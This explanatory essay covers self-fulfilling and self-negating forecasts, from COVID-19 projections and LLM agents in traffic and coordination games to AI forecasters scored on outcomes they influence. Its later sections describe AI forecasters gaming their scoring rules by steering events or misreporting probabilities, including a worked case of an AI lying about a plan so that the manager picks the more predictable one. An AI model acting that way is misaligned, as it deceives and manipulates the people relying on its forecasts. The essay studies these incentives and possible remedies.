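The left side is the forecast, and the last term is the projection for one response x. To turn projections into a forecast, a modeller also has to estimate how likely each response is, and that likelihood can depend on what the modeller publishes.

Suppose a government will either adopt all four measures, with 13,000 projected deaths, or do nothing, with 510,000. If the two choices are equally likely, the expected number of deaths is about 260,000. If publishing the projections makes the government 90% likely to adopt the measures, the expected number falls to about 63,000. Publication therefore lowers the forecast by almost 200,000 deaths, although the projection for each choice stays the same.

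The projection of 510,000 deaths assumed that nobody would do anything. Publishing it probably made that many deaths less likely, so it was self-negating, but this didn't make the conditional claim false. *Model uncertainty, the COVID-19 pandemic, and the science-policy interface* asserts that the Imperial model "wildly exaggerated" outcomes such as daily deaths. A count of deaths under lockdown can't show that the 510,000 figure was exaggerated, because that figure assumed no response. A fairer comparison uses the scenario closest to what people did. The UK passed 100,000 recorded deaths in January 2021, far more than the 13,000 projected for all four measures. This doesn't refute the model either, since the UK didn't follow the simulated schedule, but it hardly suggests that the model always exaggerated.

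The same reasoning can protect a bad model. Ortmann (2025) warns in *Performative paternalism* that modellers could excuse any failed prediction by saying that people reacted to it. If Report 9 had projected two million British deaths, the death count couldn't have disproved that figure either.

Researchers can still check the projection's inputs. If 81% of Britain's 65 million people were infected and 0.9% of those infected died, there would be about 470,000 deaths, close to the published 510,000. Ferguson and colleagues put the fatality rate between 0.4% and 1.4%, and that range alone would put the projection anywhere from about 230,000 to 790,000 deaths. Later studies could measure the fatality rate whether or not there was a lockdown.

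*Non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe* (NIHR Imperial BRC, 2020) reports that Imperial researchers later estimated that lockdown and other measures had saved 470,000 lives in the UK by 4 May 2020. This estimate seems consistent with Report 9 but can't confirm it, because it also comes from a model of what would have happened without those measures, which nobody observed.

Conditional projections can still affect their own accuracy. For example, Report 9 assumed that half of households would comply with quarantine. If its figures frightened more households into complying, the projection would understate the policy's effect, even though the government had adopted the policy as assumed.

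### Testing projections whose conditions came true

The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub published 14 rounds of conditional projections between February 2021 and November 2022, each covering the next 12 to 52 weeks. In each round, four to nine teams projected cases, hospitalisations and deaths under the same four scenarios, and the hub then combined their results. The scenarios usually combined two levels of one uncertain factor, such as vaccine uptake, with two levels of another, such as how easily a new variant spread.

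In *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023) separated two reasons a projection could be wrong. The scenario might not have happened, or the models might have been wrong about its consequences. They first checked the scenarios. Of the 19 factors they could compare with later data, 14 mostly stayed between the two assumed levels. But variants that nobody had anticipated invalidated the assumptions of half the rounds of projections, after 22 weeks on average.

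To test the models, Howerton and colleagues discarded the weeks after such a variant became dominant and kept the scenarios closest to what had happened, which left 31% of the original pairs of scenario and week. For these pairs, the combined projections' ranges contained the true figure 78% to 80% of the time, when they should have done so 95% of the time. The combined projections were therefore overconfident, but much less so than the typical single model, whose ranges contained the true figure only about 40% of the time.

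The combined projections also had 39% to 58% less error than an assumption that numbers would stay level, on a score that penalises both misses and overly wide ranges. They did worse than forecasts made four weeks ahead, which usually had more recent data. They were weakest at predicting increases, correctly identifying only 24% of the periods when numbers rose.

This is a reasonable way to test a projection, but choosing the closest scenarios afterwards favours the models. The selected scenarios should have given the most accurate projections, but did so in only 24 of 42 comparisons. In the others, the models were sometimes right for the wrong reasons. Howerton and colleagues suggest rerunning the models with the conditions that actually occurred, which would also be a good test of Report 9.

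The evaluation could not cover the hub's scenarios about distancing and similar measures because the necessary data were missing. It therefore can't show whether models correctly estimate how many lives a lockdown saves. A model that accurately projected deaths under a lockdown could still be wrong about deaths without one.

### Should good effects count in a model's favour?

Van Basshuysen and colleagues argue that epidemic models should not be judged on accuracy alone. If a model helped to prevent deaths, they would count that in its favour, but only when evaluating it afterwards. They say modellers should not build, choose or release a model for the sake of its effects, a practice they call "wishful modelling".

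In *Austinian model evaluation* (2023), van Basshuysen went further and argued that changing the world can be a legitimate purpose of a model. The main example is mechanism design, in which economists use models to write the rules of auctions and other markets. An auction model succeeds if it produces the intended kind of bidding.

The philosophers Eric Winsberg and Stephanie Harvard, whom Ortmann quotes, reply that performativity "is never a legitimate purpose for a model". Citizens and ministers need unslanted figures to weigh the harms of lockdowns against the benefits. A modeller who picks a worst case for its effect on behaviour makes that judgement for them.

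Ortmann identifies four wrongs in using projections to steer the public. Scientists conceal that they are trying to persuade, take over a decision that belongs to politicians, misdescribe the epidemic, and may impose an outcome that some people reasonably oppose. Ortmann also finds it unworkable to consider a projection's effects only after publication, because a modeller who expects a figure to cause harm can't ignore this when deciding whether to publish it. The restriction would be hard to maintain, too, if funders and colleagues praised models for the lives they saved, because modellers would know this when they built the next one.

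Steering could also reduce public trust in scientists, though the evidence is indirect. Van Basshuysen and colleagues suggest that scepticism about the Imperial figures may have contributed to the British government's rejection of the short lockdown that SAGE called for in autumn 2020. This is conjecture, and the case involves no proven manipulation. But if people trust scientists less after mistaking an honest projection for a failed forecast, they would probably trust them even less after discovering a deliberate exaggeration.

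Ortmann thinks steering can be acceptable when it is open, as when a government commissions an auction design, and that it is sometimes unavoidable. For example, experts who describe climate change as a problem in which every country gains by continuing to pollute may discourage countries from cooperating. Once a model has such an effect, keeping it, replacing it and saying nothing all influence the outcome. Ortmann concludes that scientists are then justified in making a choice on other people's behalf. That seems right when the evidence supports two models equally well, but it doesn't justify hiding the reason. Ortmann objects that a summary for policymakers has no room for an elaborate explanation, but a sentence would often be enough.

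More recently, in *Performative Power in Science*, van Basshuysen argues that the real danger is influence out of proportion to the evidence. For example, governments justified austerity with a finding by two Harvard economists that public debt above 90% of GDP was associated with negative growth. Other researchers later found a spreadsheet error and flaws in the method. By this standard, Report 9's influence was legitimate only to the extent that its evidence was good. But van Basshuysen admits that an overblown warning may sometimes have better consequences than an accurate one.

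### The doctor's warning

Van Basshuysen and colleagues defend their view with an analogy. A doctor tells a patient that he will probably die of a heart attack within ten years if he keeps smoking, drinking and avoiding exercise. The patient changes his habits and survives. Nobody would call the doctor incompetent just because the patient didn't die.

The analogy with a doctor warning a smoker is a good defence of Report 9 against people who compare its projected 510,000 deaths with the actual death count. The doctor's warning is about what could happen if the patient keeps smoking, so it isn't inaccurate just because the patient quits and survives. The analogy is therefore no reason to excuse an inaccurate model because it had good effects. The doctor also has records of many people who kept smoking, whereas nobody had seen an unchecked COVID-19 epidemic run its course in Britain.

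A patient who asks for medical advice bears most of the consequences of following it, but in an epidemic a café owner may lose a business to protect elderly strangers. People can reasonably disagree about how much to ask of the owner, and a modeller has no special authority to decide.

Suppose the doctor believes the risk is 10% but tells the patient it is 60%, and the patient gives up smoking. He may well live longer, but most people would still think the doctor had wronged him. Intending to influence someone isn't wrong in itself, since a doctor may warn a patient in order to change his habits. But the doctor may not misstate the risk to do it.

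### When an alarming figure would save lives

A forecaster may also be tempted to exaggerate. Suppose the best estimate is 100,000 deaths if people carry on as normal, and publishing 300,000 instead would save 5,000 more lives by keeping more people at home. If people discovered the exaggeration, they might ignore the next warning, leading to 10,000 more deaths. On these invented figures, lying would increase deaths on average only if the chance of discovery were above 50%. The risk of losing trust is therefore not enough to rule out every lie. But however small the chance of discovery, one could still object that the forecaster would be deciding for everyone else how much to give up, and using a false figure to get their agreement.

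The forecaster should therefore publish 100,000, but can encourage people to act by publishing early, using a clear graph, and showing how many lives each measure would save. The forecaster can also publish a worst case, if they state how likely it is, and openly recommend staying at home, if they present this as a judgement about benefits and drawbacks, not a result of the model. In the rare case where either of two forecasts would come true once published, as with a strong bandwagon effect in an election, the forecaster can choose the one that saves lives without deceiving anyone.

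An honest forecast can also be too reassuring. Suppose a forecaster expects 100,000 deaths if nobody changes their behaviour, but 60,000 if people respond to the warning, as the forecaster thinks they will. The accurate forecast is then 60,000, but publishing that figure alone might persuade people that they needn't take precautions, and more of them would die. The forecaster can reduce this risk by publishing both figures and explaining what behaviour would lead to each.

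## AI agents that act on the same traffic forecast

When a warning about an epidemic keeps people at home, fewer fall ill, but a traffic warning can backfire by keeping drivers off a nearly empty road. Takahiro Ezaki, Naoto Imura and Katsuhiro Nishinari of the University of Tokyo produced this result in 2026 with AI agents, programs that use a language model to make choices on someone's behalf. Their paper, *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, also reports tests of people on the same roads.

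### The two-road game

Each morning, N commuters choose between two identical roads from a suburb to a business district. If n of them take a road, the trip along it lasts

20 + 80n/N minutes.

A nearly empty road takes about 20 minutes, a road with half the drivers takes 60, and a road with all of them takes 100. The average is lowest, at 60 minutes, when the drivers split evenly, and nobody can then gain by switching. In Braess's network, drivers who each pursued their own interest made everyone slower. Here the even split serves both self-interest and the common good, so drivers lose time only by failing to spread out. If fifty commuters each chose a road by tossing a coin, they would average 60.8 minutes.

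The researchers used 50 agents, all running on GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, without extended reasoning. Every morning each agent received the rules, its own roads and travel times for the last five days, and a traffic broadcast. The prompt also told it to think about how the other drivers might react to the same information. Agents couldn't communicate or see one another's choices. The researchers tested four broadcasts, with ten runs of 60 days each, and measured the results from day 6:

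| Broadcast | Average trip (minutes) | Agents changing roads each day | Agents taking the road that was quieter the day before |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 99% | 96% |
| Yesterday's travel times | 71 | 66% | 69% |
| A tip naming the less crowded road | 64 | 71% | 54% |
| The same tip plus a warning | 95 | 7% | 4% |

The one-sentence warning was that "many drivers are expected to see this same information and switch" to the named road, which might therefore become congested.

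Agents without a broadcast did badly because they all drew the same conclusion from their own trips. In one run, 29 agents took the slower road and 21 took the other. The next day all 29 switched roads and 19 of the other 21 stayed, so 48 agents ended up on the same road. The agents kept swinging between the two roads in this way.

### Stuck on the slow road

With the warning, about 96% of the agents took the same road day after day. At a typical split of 47 to 3, the trip takes 95 minutes on the crowded road and 25 on the quiet one. If one agent switched to the quiet road, it would be the fourth car there and its trip would take 26 minutes, 69 fewer than before. The pattern is therefore not an equilibrium, unlike the jam in Braess's network.

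The agents stayed on the crowded road even though their own records showed one slow trip after another and the broadcast named the quieter road every morning. In one run, 89% of their explanations mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road. These explanations may not reflect how the model reached its choices, though they fit what the agents did. In smaller groups of 20, even the rare agent that tried the empty road and had a fast trip typically went back to the crowded one the next day. The researchers continued all ten runs to day 100, and the crowding persisted in every run.

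The warning was self-negating, because predicting a rush to the quiet road prevented one. It also made the tip more accurate. The road named in the tip stayed nearly empty, whereas without the warning slightly more than half the agents took it on average, so it was often the busier one. A forecaster judged only on whether the named road turned out quieter would therefore prefer to include the warning, even though it made the average trip 30 minutes longer.

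### Bias and variation

The extra travel time has two parts. Let f be the share of drivers on a given day who choose the road that was less crowded the day before. Averaged over many days,

mean travel time = 60 + 160 × [(mean of f − ½)² + variance of f].

The first part is the time added by bias, which arises when drivers favour the same option on average. The second is the time added by day-to-day variation. If f alternated between 30% and 70%, its mean would be 50% and bias would add no time, but the variance of 0.04 would add 6.4 minutes.

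With the warning, bias added about 34 minutes and variation only 0.2. Without any broadcast, bias also added about 34 minutes, although the agents leaned the opposite way, nearly all taking yesterday's quieter road. With the bare tip, bias added 0.4 minutes and variation 4. The formula follows from the travel times alone and holds for any drivers, so it doesn't explain why the agents chose as they did. But it suggests that a group with a strong bias would benefit from members who lean the other way.

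### Warning only some agents

The researchers tried this by warning some agents and giving the rest the previous day's travel times. In groups of 20, the average trip took 71 minutes when no agents were warned, 65 minutes with 5 warned, 69 with 10, 80 with 15 and 95 with all 20.

Agents that saw travel times chose the previously quieter road about 70% of the time, and warned agents chose it about 4% of the time. If 30% of the group receives the warning, about 50% of all agents choose that road (0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 4%). Warning a minority was much better than warning everyone, but no better than giving everyone the bare tip, which led to 64-minute trips in the larger groups. An operator would also need to know in advance how each message affects the agents.

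Giving the agents more information did not reliably shorten trips. Adding yesterday's travel times to the warning cut the average trip from 95 to 86 minutes, but adding them to the bare tip raised the average from 64 to 80, because more agents tried to take the faster road.

Withdrawing the warning also caused trouble at first. On day 31 of some runs, the researchers replaced the whole message with the previous day's travel times. At least 96% of the agents then took the road that had been almost empty, and trips that morning averaged 94 to 100 minutes. The swings shrank over the following days, and trips averaged 67 to 74 minutes from day 36 to day 50.

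### Other models and more reasoning

The researchers repeated the comparison with other models and with different amounts of reasoning before each choice. The average trips, in minutes over five runs, were:

| Model | Tip | Tip plus warning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, no reasoning (repeat) | 64 | 92 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, low reasoning | 67 | 70 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, medium reasoning | 62 | 75 |
| GPT-6 Luna, no reasoning | 68 | 78 |
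| GPT-6 Luna, medium reasoning (its default) | 92 | 90 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85 | 88 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78 | 83 |

The warning made Claude and Gemini agents avoid the named road more, but they did not meet the researchers' definition of locking onto one road. This required a lopsided split, the same majority road for at least ten days in a row, and no more than 20% of agents changing roads each day. Three of the five Claude runs with the warning exceeded the 20% limit by less than one percentage point.

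The warning added only three to five minutes for these two models, but that doesn't mean they coped well. Their trips were already slow because only about a quarter of their agents took the named road when given the tip alone. The warning cut that share to 13%, which increased the delay from bias by more than ten minutes. It also made their choices steadier, which reduced the delay from variation and offset much of that increase.

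Reasoning reduced the warning's effect on GPT-5.4 mini, and none of its runs with reasoning locked onto one road. Reasoning had the opposite effect on GPT-6 Luna, a newer OpenAI model. With its default reasoning, Luna locked onto one road in all ten runs, with or without the warning. Given only the tip, Luna mentioned other drivers switching or crowding in 88% of its explanations in one run, compared with 61% for GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning. Luna may have inferred the warning itself. If so, leaving the warning out of a broadcast won't protect agents that can infer it.

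### People on the same roads

The researchers also recruited 240 people to play the game in 12 groups of 20 for 40 rounds, with a bonus for shorter trips. Six groups saw yesterday's travel times and six saw the tip and warning. Trips averaged about 62 minutes with either message, the same as if all 20 players had decided by coin toss. GPT-5.4 mini agents in groups of 20 averaged 73 minutes with the travel times and 96 with the warning.

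About four in five people said the broadcast had influenced them moderately or strongly, but they responded in different ways. Some usually took the named road, others usually avoided it, and most kept the same habit throughout the session. Among those who saw the warning, 11 of 120 people took the named road less than a tenth of the time, compared with 98 of 100 agents. The variety in people's responses probably helped their groups to balance, though the experiment didn't isolate its effect.

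The comparison between people and agents is flawed because only the agents were instructed to consider how others might react. That instruction may have encouraged the second-guessing that kept agents on the crowded road. It can't by itself explain the rise from 64 to 95 minutes, because it was in the prompt for every broadcast, but the warning might have had less effect without it.

Another 240 people then shared the roads with GPT-5.4 mini agents in 24 groups of 20. Everyone received the tip and warning. The people knew that some players were AI, but not how many.

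| Agents in the group | Agents' average trip (minutes) | People's average trip | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61.2 | 61.3 | 61.3 |
| 10 | 66.5 | 57.2 | 61.9 |
| 15 | 80.2 | 43.5 | 71.0 |

If 15 agents take one road and five people take the other, the agents travel for 80 minutes and the people for 40. The groups came close to this outcome because the people learned which road was less crowded. In groups with 15 agents, the share of people taking the named road rose from 62% in the first few rounds to 95% in the last ten. The people didn't need to know how much of the group was AI to learn this. On average, they guessed 63% when the true figure was 25%, and 69% when it was 75%.

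With ten agents in the group, people could nearly balance the roads by filling the one the agents avoided, but with 15 agents, the remaining five people were too few to do so. The group's average trip of 71 minutes was far shorter than the 96 minutes in an all-agent group, but agents' trips took almost twice as long as people's. If commuters relied on such agents, those who delegated the choice would have the longer trips. In a group split 15 to 5, one agent that switched roads would have cut its own trip from 80 minutes to 44.

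In all eight sets of three groups that the researchers compared, the groups with more agents were more lopsided. Their significance test (p = 0.004) assumes that the sets were independent, but some shared recruitment sessions. Tests that allowed for this had too few independent units to reach the usual 5% threshold. Still, every group with 15 agents was more lopsided than every group with five or ten. How far this applies outside the game is less certain, because real commuters have more than two routes and may use agents built on different models.

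### Is similarity the cause?

The researchers attribute the crowding to agents with the same model reading the same message in the same way, but they did not test groups that mixed different models, which would have been the obvious check. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) offer more direct evidence from a simpler experiment in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*. They asked 16 language models to name things such as a city or a colour, and promised a reward only if the answer differed from another player's. Two copies of the same model still matched 27% of the time, compared with 8% for pairs drawn from all the models and 4% for pairs of people.

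The models usually reasoned sensibly that they should pick something obscure, but copies often picked the same obscure thing. Telling a model that it was playing against its own copy lowered the matching rate by only two percentage points. When models were told to list up to 100 answers and then choose one at random, copies matched 12% of the time, so the models could do better than they did by default. Matching rates also varied widely between models, from 11% for DeepSeek-R1 to 93% for Gemma 3 27B. All 16 models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

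*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) found a similar contrast in two-player games. Copies of the same model generally did well when they had to make the same choice, but several models with publicly available weights did worse than a standard game-theory benchmark when their copies had to choose differently.

If agents think alike, a better model can lose its advantage as more people use it. In the minority game, players repeatedly choose one of two sides, and those on the less crowded side gain a point while the others lose one. In *Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026), 11 agents played this game, some using Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest a weaker Gemini model. A single Pro agent scored 0.11 points more per round than the weaker agents. Two or three Pro agents had no advantage, and six scored 0.33 points less. Six is a majority of 11, so six agents that all choose the same side always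 lose. The pilot was small, with one to three runs per setting, and the single agent's advantage could be chance.

Similar choices aren't always harmful. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, simulated a market in which AI traders with accurate information moved the price closer to an asset's true value. When every trader read commentary that wrongly called the asset overvalued, the pricing error rose to between five and seven times its baseline. To explain why a larger population doesn't remove shared errors, they divide the variance of the agents' average error into two parts:

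ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/N,

where σ² is the variance of one agent's error, ρ is the correlation between agents' errors and N is the number of agents. The second part shrinks as N grows, but the first does not. In a test of seven models, the part that remained was about half of a single model's variance.

Ross and colleagues also found that more capable models made more closely correlated choices, whether or not they came from the same company. Using several suppliers may therefore help less than the results of Ballestero and colleagues suggest. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) reports that mixing different models increased overload when a shared resource was scarce, though it reduced it when the resource was plentiful.

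In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026), groups of three or four agents overloaded a shared resource in 72.5% of rounds with larger models and 53.8% with smaller ones. Deciding by suitably weighted coin tosses would have overloaded it in about 26% to 31% of rounds in two of the setups tested. Other settings also differed between the runs, so model size may not explain the whole gap between larger and smaller models.

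### Giving each agent something different

Agents may need a way to make different choices even when their shared information is correct. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) tested this with two computer servers, one of which had recovered from a failure. In the last round, nine agents still had jobs to finish. The recovered server could process six jobs and the other server two.

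When all nine Claude Haiku 5.5 agents saw a record of a successful job on the recovered server and knew that a recovery would last, they all chose that server in every run. Six jobs finished, and the other server sat idle. If two of the agents had used the idle server, eight jobs would have finished. An agent that switched to it would have been certain to succeed, compared with a two-in-three chance on the crowded server. Even so, sharing the record cut missed deadlines from about 30% to 19%.

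The researchers then gave each agent a number without saying what to do with it. Agents running on GPT-6.1 Sol or Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite spread out more and finished more jobs when the numbers within a group differed than when they were identical. An earlier paper by the same team, *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026), reported that agents given a common identifier all used it to reach the same decision, while private random numbers brought results close to those of independent choices.

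Private numbers help only if agents use them. Chong and colleagues gave one to every player in the minority game, but few choices followed it and the stronger model did not regain its advantage. The format of shared information can also matter. In *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), GPT agents synchronized when they read numerical summaries of one another's positions but not when they read histograms. Claude agents showed the reverse pattern at the stronger of two settings for how much they influenced one another.

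## AI forecasters scored on outcomes they can influence

The agents in the traffic game read someone else's forecast, but some AI systems make their own. Developers usually judge these systems by comparing their forecasts with what happened. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) includes a prompt that tells a language model to minimise its squared error. *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) describes models that wrote out different lines of reasoning. The developers ranked these by how close each came to the actual outcome, then used them for training. If a forecast can affect the outcome, a forecaster can also improve its score by changing what happens.

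### Why honesty usually pays

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. The rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. Squared error, also called the Brier score, is strictly proper. If the forecast is p and the event's true probability is q, the expected squared error is

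(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first part comes from the forecast being wrong and the second from the event being uncertain. Even a perfect forecaster has an expected error of 0.21 on an event with a 70% chance. If the forecast does not affect q, the second part is fixed, and the forecaster can lower the expected error only by moving p closer to q.

Now suppose that publishing p makes the event's probability

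q = 0.2 + 0.7p.

The forecaster can then reduce the second part too, by making the event more certain:

| Published forecast | Event's actual probability | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.20 |
| 50% | 55% | 0.25 |
| 66.7% | 66.7% | 0.22 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.10 |

Only a forecast of two-thirds is self-consistent, meaning that it matches the probability that results from publishing it. A forecast of 100% is 10 points too high, but its expected error is less than half that of the honest two-thirds forecast. Even a forecast of 0%, which is 20 points too low, scores slightly better than the honest one.

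Other scoring rules have the same problem. The logarithmic score, which developers use to train language models, gives a forecast of 100% an infinite penalty if the event doesn't happen. That discourages a forecast of 100%, but the best-scoring forecast in this example is still about 96%, and the event then happens 87% of the time. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that no strictly proper rule avoids the problem in every case. It also shows that if the forecast's influence on the outcome follows a smooth curve drawn at random, under fairly mild conditions, a forecast between 0% and 100% almost never both scores best and matches the event's resulting probability.

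The reward for dishonesty is smaller when the forecast has less influence. Suppose the true probability q rises by b for each unit increase in the forecast p. Under squared error, if the best-scoring forecast lies between 0 and 1, it differs from q by b(p − ½). The biased coin described at the beginning had b = 0.2, so its optimal forecast of 83% was about seven points too high. For a self-negating forecast, b is negative, and the best-scoring forecast is closer to 50% than the true probability is.

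Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts over five possible outcomes, with randomly generated linear influence. Across 948 runs, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10. The errors were therefore often large enough to matter to a decision-maker, but because the influence was randomly generated, the results give little indication of how strongly a real forecast moves events.

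### Predict-O-Matic

The AI researcher Abram Demski explored this problem in a 2019 short story, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, about a forecasting system designed only to be accurate. A later post, *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World*, highlights two concerns from the story. One is that the system's answers will shape events: "If it says stocks will rise, they'll rise." The other is that the system will nudge the world towards whatever is easiest to predict.

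A system can have the first problem without the second. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI publishes the chance p of a run on a bank, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. The actual chance of a run is

p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9),

so forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all come true. Suppose the newspaper keeps updating its forecast to match the latest actual chance. If it starts below 60%, the forecast settles at 10%, and if it starts above 60%, it settles at 90%. This procedure never compares the two futures, and whether the bank survives depends largely on the first figure published.

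A system that searched for the best score would predict a run with certainty. Forecasts of 10% and 90% both have an expected squared error of 0.09, but announcing 100% would make a run about 95% likely and reduce the expected error to 0.05. The newspaper could protect the bank from the first system by starting with a low figure, but this one would reach 100% from any starting figure.

It isn't obvious which of these an advanced AI forecaster would resemble. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) point out in *Conditioning Predictive Models* that a model's own predictions did not affect the historical data it was trained on. Training therefore neither rewards nor penalises taking that influence into account, so what the model does once people read its forecasts depends on how it generalises. Even a model with no concept of itself could produce self-fulfilling forecasts. If it had learned that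 some AI's published predictions usually come true, it might predict what that AI would publish and give the same forecast.

Hubinger and colleagues fear that a model choosing its predictions for accuracy would favour highly predictable worlds, including terrible ones, because "live humans are harder to predict than dead ones". People would presumably refuse to carry out a plan forecast to end in disaster, but their refusals would favour futures that merely look good to those reading the forecast. People also sometimes have reason to act in ways that help a forecast of a bad outcome come true. A shareholder who hears that a price will fall does better to sell, even though shareholders as a group would prefer that nobody sold.

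This extreme outcome requires much more than a flawed scoring rule. The model would also have to search for predictions that influence events, understand how people would respond, and have enough influence to bring the outcome about. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists several ways this search could begin. For example, a model might compare possible answers by their expected score, or competition between companies might favour models whose forecasts happen to make the world easier to predict.

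### Learners that change their own data

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested selection of this kind in small simulations. In the first, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers, each zero on average, so it should predict zero for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly zero in the next round, so a bad prediction now makes the next round easier.

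Learners trained by ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts a model to reduce its current error, almost never exploited this. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, in which many learners train in parallel and copies of the best fifth regularly replace the worst fifth. With large populations, the learners often made the bad prediction. The scoring rule had not changed, but any learner that happened to predict above 0.5 had an easier next round, so the selection step could copy it.

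In a second test, a learner could "cooperate", which lost it half a point immediately and gained it one point in the next round. Krueger and colleagues set it to count only the current round's points, so it should never have cooperated. Population-based training again produced cooperation. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, also produced it in three of five runs, without selection between learners. A learner that cooperated in one round usually cooperated in the next, so its records linked cooperating to high rewards.

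Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site whose recommender predicts which article a user will click. Showing an article increases the user's interest in that topic, and users who dislike what they see visit less often. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but also changed users' interests more and changed the mix of users faster. Recommenders trained this way caused more change than equally accurate ordinary ones when accuracy was above 60%, and less when it was below.

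The researchers built the influence on users into the simulation, so it can't show how much real recommenders change their users. The simulation does show that a developer can make a model steer users more by changing how training selects models, even if the scoring rule stays the same. A company that tried several forecasters on the public and kept the most accurate one would be making a similar selection.

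As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues moved each learner to a different copy of the environment after every round, so that another learner benefited from its bad prediction. This largely worked in the two simple tests but failed on the news site.

### Scoring forecasts that nobody saw

Scoring only forecasts that can't have influenced anyone removes the reward for steering outcomes. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, call a system trained this way a counterfactual oracle. On a small, randomly chosen share of occasions, nobody sees the forecast, and an automatic process later compares it with the outcome. On all other occasions, people read the forecast, but it earns no score. The system's best strategy is therefore to predict what would happen if nobody read the forecast.

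Published forecasts can be wrong because they change the outcome. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If investors saw a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 without a forecast earned 7.8 after a published forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones. For that company, the self-consistent forecast, meaning the one that would have come true once published, was 10.5.

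Users may want a warning to prove wrong because people acted on it. A hospital needs to know how likely its patients are to develop sepsis if they aren't treated, and *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) argues that people who ask an AI about future risks want self-negating predictions. But an investor or a train passenger needs to know what will happen once everyone has read the forecast.

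Hiding forecasts also has drawbacks. If users hide one forecast in a hundred, they have to ask 100,000 questions to get 1,000 scored answers, and they can't use those 1,000 answers. If they ask a second AI the same question instead, the first one should predict a world in which people read the second one's answer. Hubinger and colleagues think this problem would be hard to avoid if there were many AI forecasters. They see somewhat more promise in asking a model to predict a world without powerful AI, or a period before the model existed, but neither approach would help users forecast tomorrow's traffic.

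### Training towards a self-consistent forecast

Alternatively, developers can accept that forecasts influence outcomes but prevent training from exploiting that influence. Ordinary retraining, as described for trains and hospitals, does this by fitting each new forecast to the latest outcome. In the opening example, a first forecast of 50% leads to 55%, then 58.5%, then 61%, and eventually two-thirds. Oesterheld and colleagues show that such training leads to self-consistent forecasts under suitable conditions.

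Retraining can also make forecasts swing back and forth, as it did with the crowded train. A self-consistent forecast can be harmful, and it can also be uninformative, as Perdomo showed for calibrated forecasts. Someone still has to choose the starting figure for the bank, which raises the same ethical question as choosing between two epidemic projections that would both come true.

Changing the scoring rule helps less. For events with two possible outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues found rules that make the best-scoring forecast as accurate as desired, provided the forecast's influence has a known limit. They also prove that no proper scoring rule can do this for three or more outcomes. The two-outcome rules make accuracy exponentially more important at some probabilities than at others, so a model might learn to predict well near 67% and badly near 50%.

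### Forecasts for each possible decision

Users can also ask for a conditional projection for each action they might take, like those made for COVID-19. If the projections affect the outcome only by influencing which action the user chooses, they can all be correct even though the user acts on them. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that conditional forecasts resolve cases in which no single published forecast could come true.

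But the forecaster can still influence which action the user takes. Suppose a manager asks an AI about two plans. Plan A would succeed half the time and plan B a quarter of the time. If the AI reports this honestly, the manager chooses A, and the expected squared error is 0.25. If the AI instead gives A a 20% chance and correctly gives B 25%, the manager chooses B, and the expected error falls to 0.19 because B's outcome is easier to predict. The manager never tries plan A and so doesn't discover the lie, just as doctors who withdraw life support don't find out whether the patient would have recovered.

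Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can't prevent this in general. One solution is to reward the AI for how well the chosen plan turns out, but the user then has to specify in advance how good each outcome would be. Hubinger and colleagues also object that rewarding the AI this way amounts to building an agent instead of a predictor.

Boeken and colleagues' other solution is to penalise only the first part of the squared error, (p − q)², and so stop rewarding predictability. Since q is unknown, the user has to estimate it from several cases with the same forecast. If the event happens in a share r of n such cases, the penalty is

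(r − p)² − r(1 − r)/(n − 1),

where the second term corrects for chance variation in r. In the first example, a forecast of 100% would then cost 0.01 on average and the honest two-thirds would cost nothing. But this requires repeated cases, so it can't be used for a single presidential election. It also leaves the lie about plan A unpunished unless the user sometimes tries that plan.

### Scoring forecasters against each other

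Hudson proposes asking two or more AIs to predict the outcome of each action and giving each AI its own score minus the average score of the others. An AI no longer benefits from steering the manager towards an action whose outcome is easier to predict, because doing so raises the others' scores just as much.

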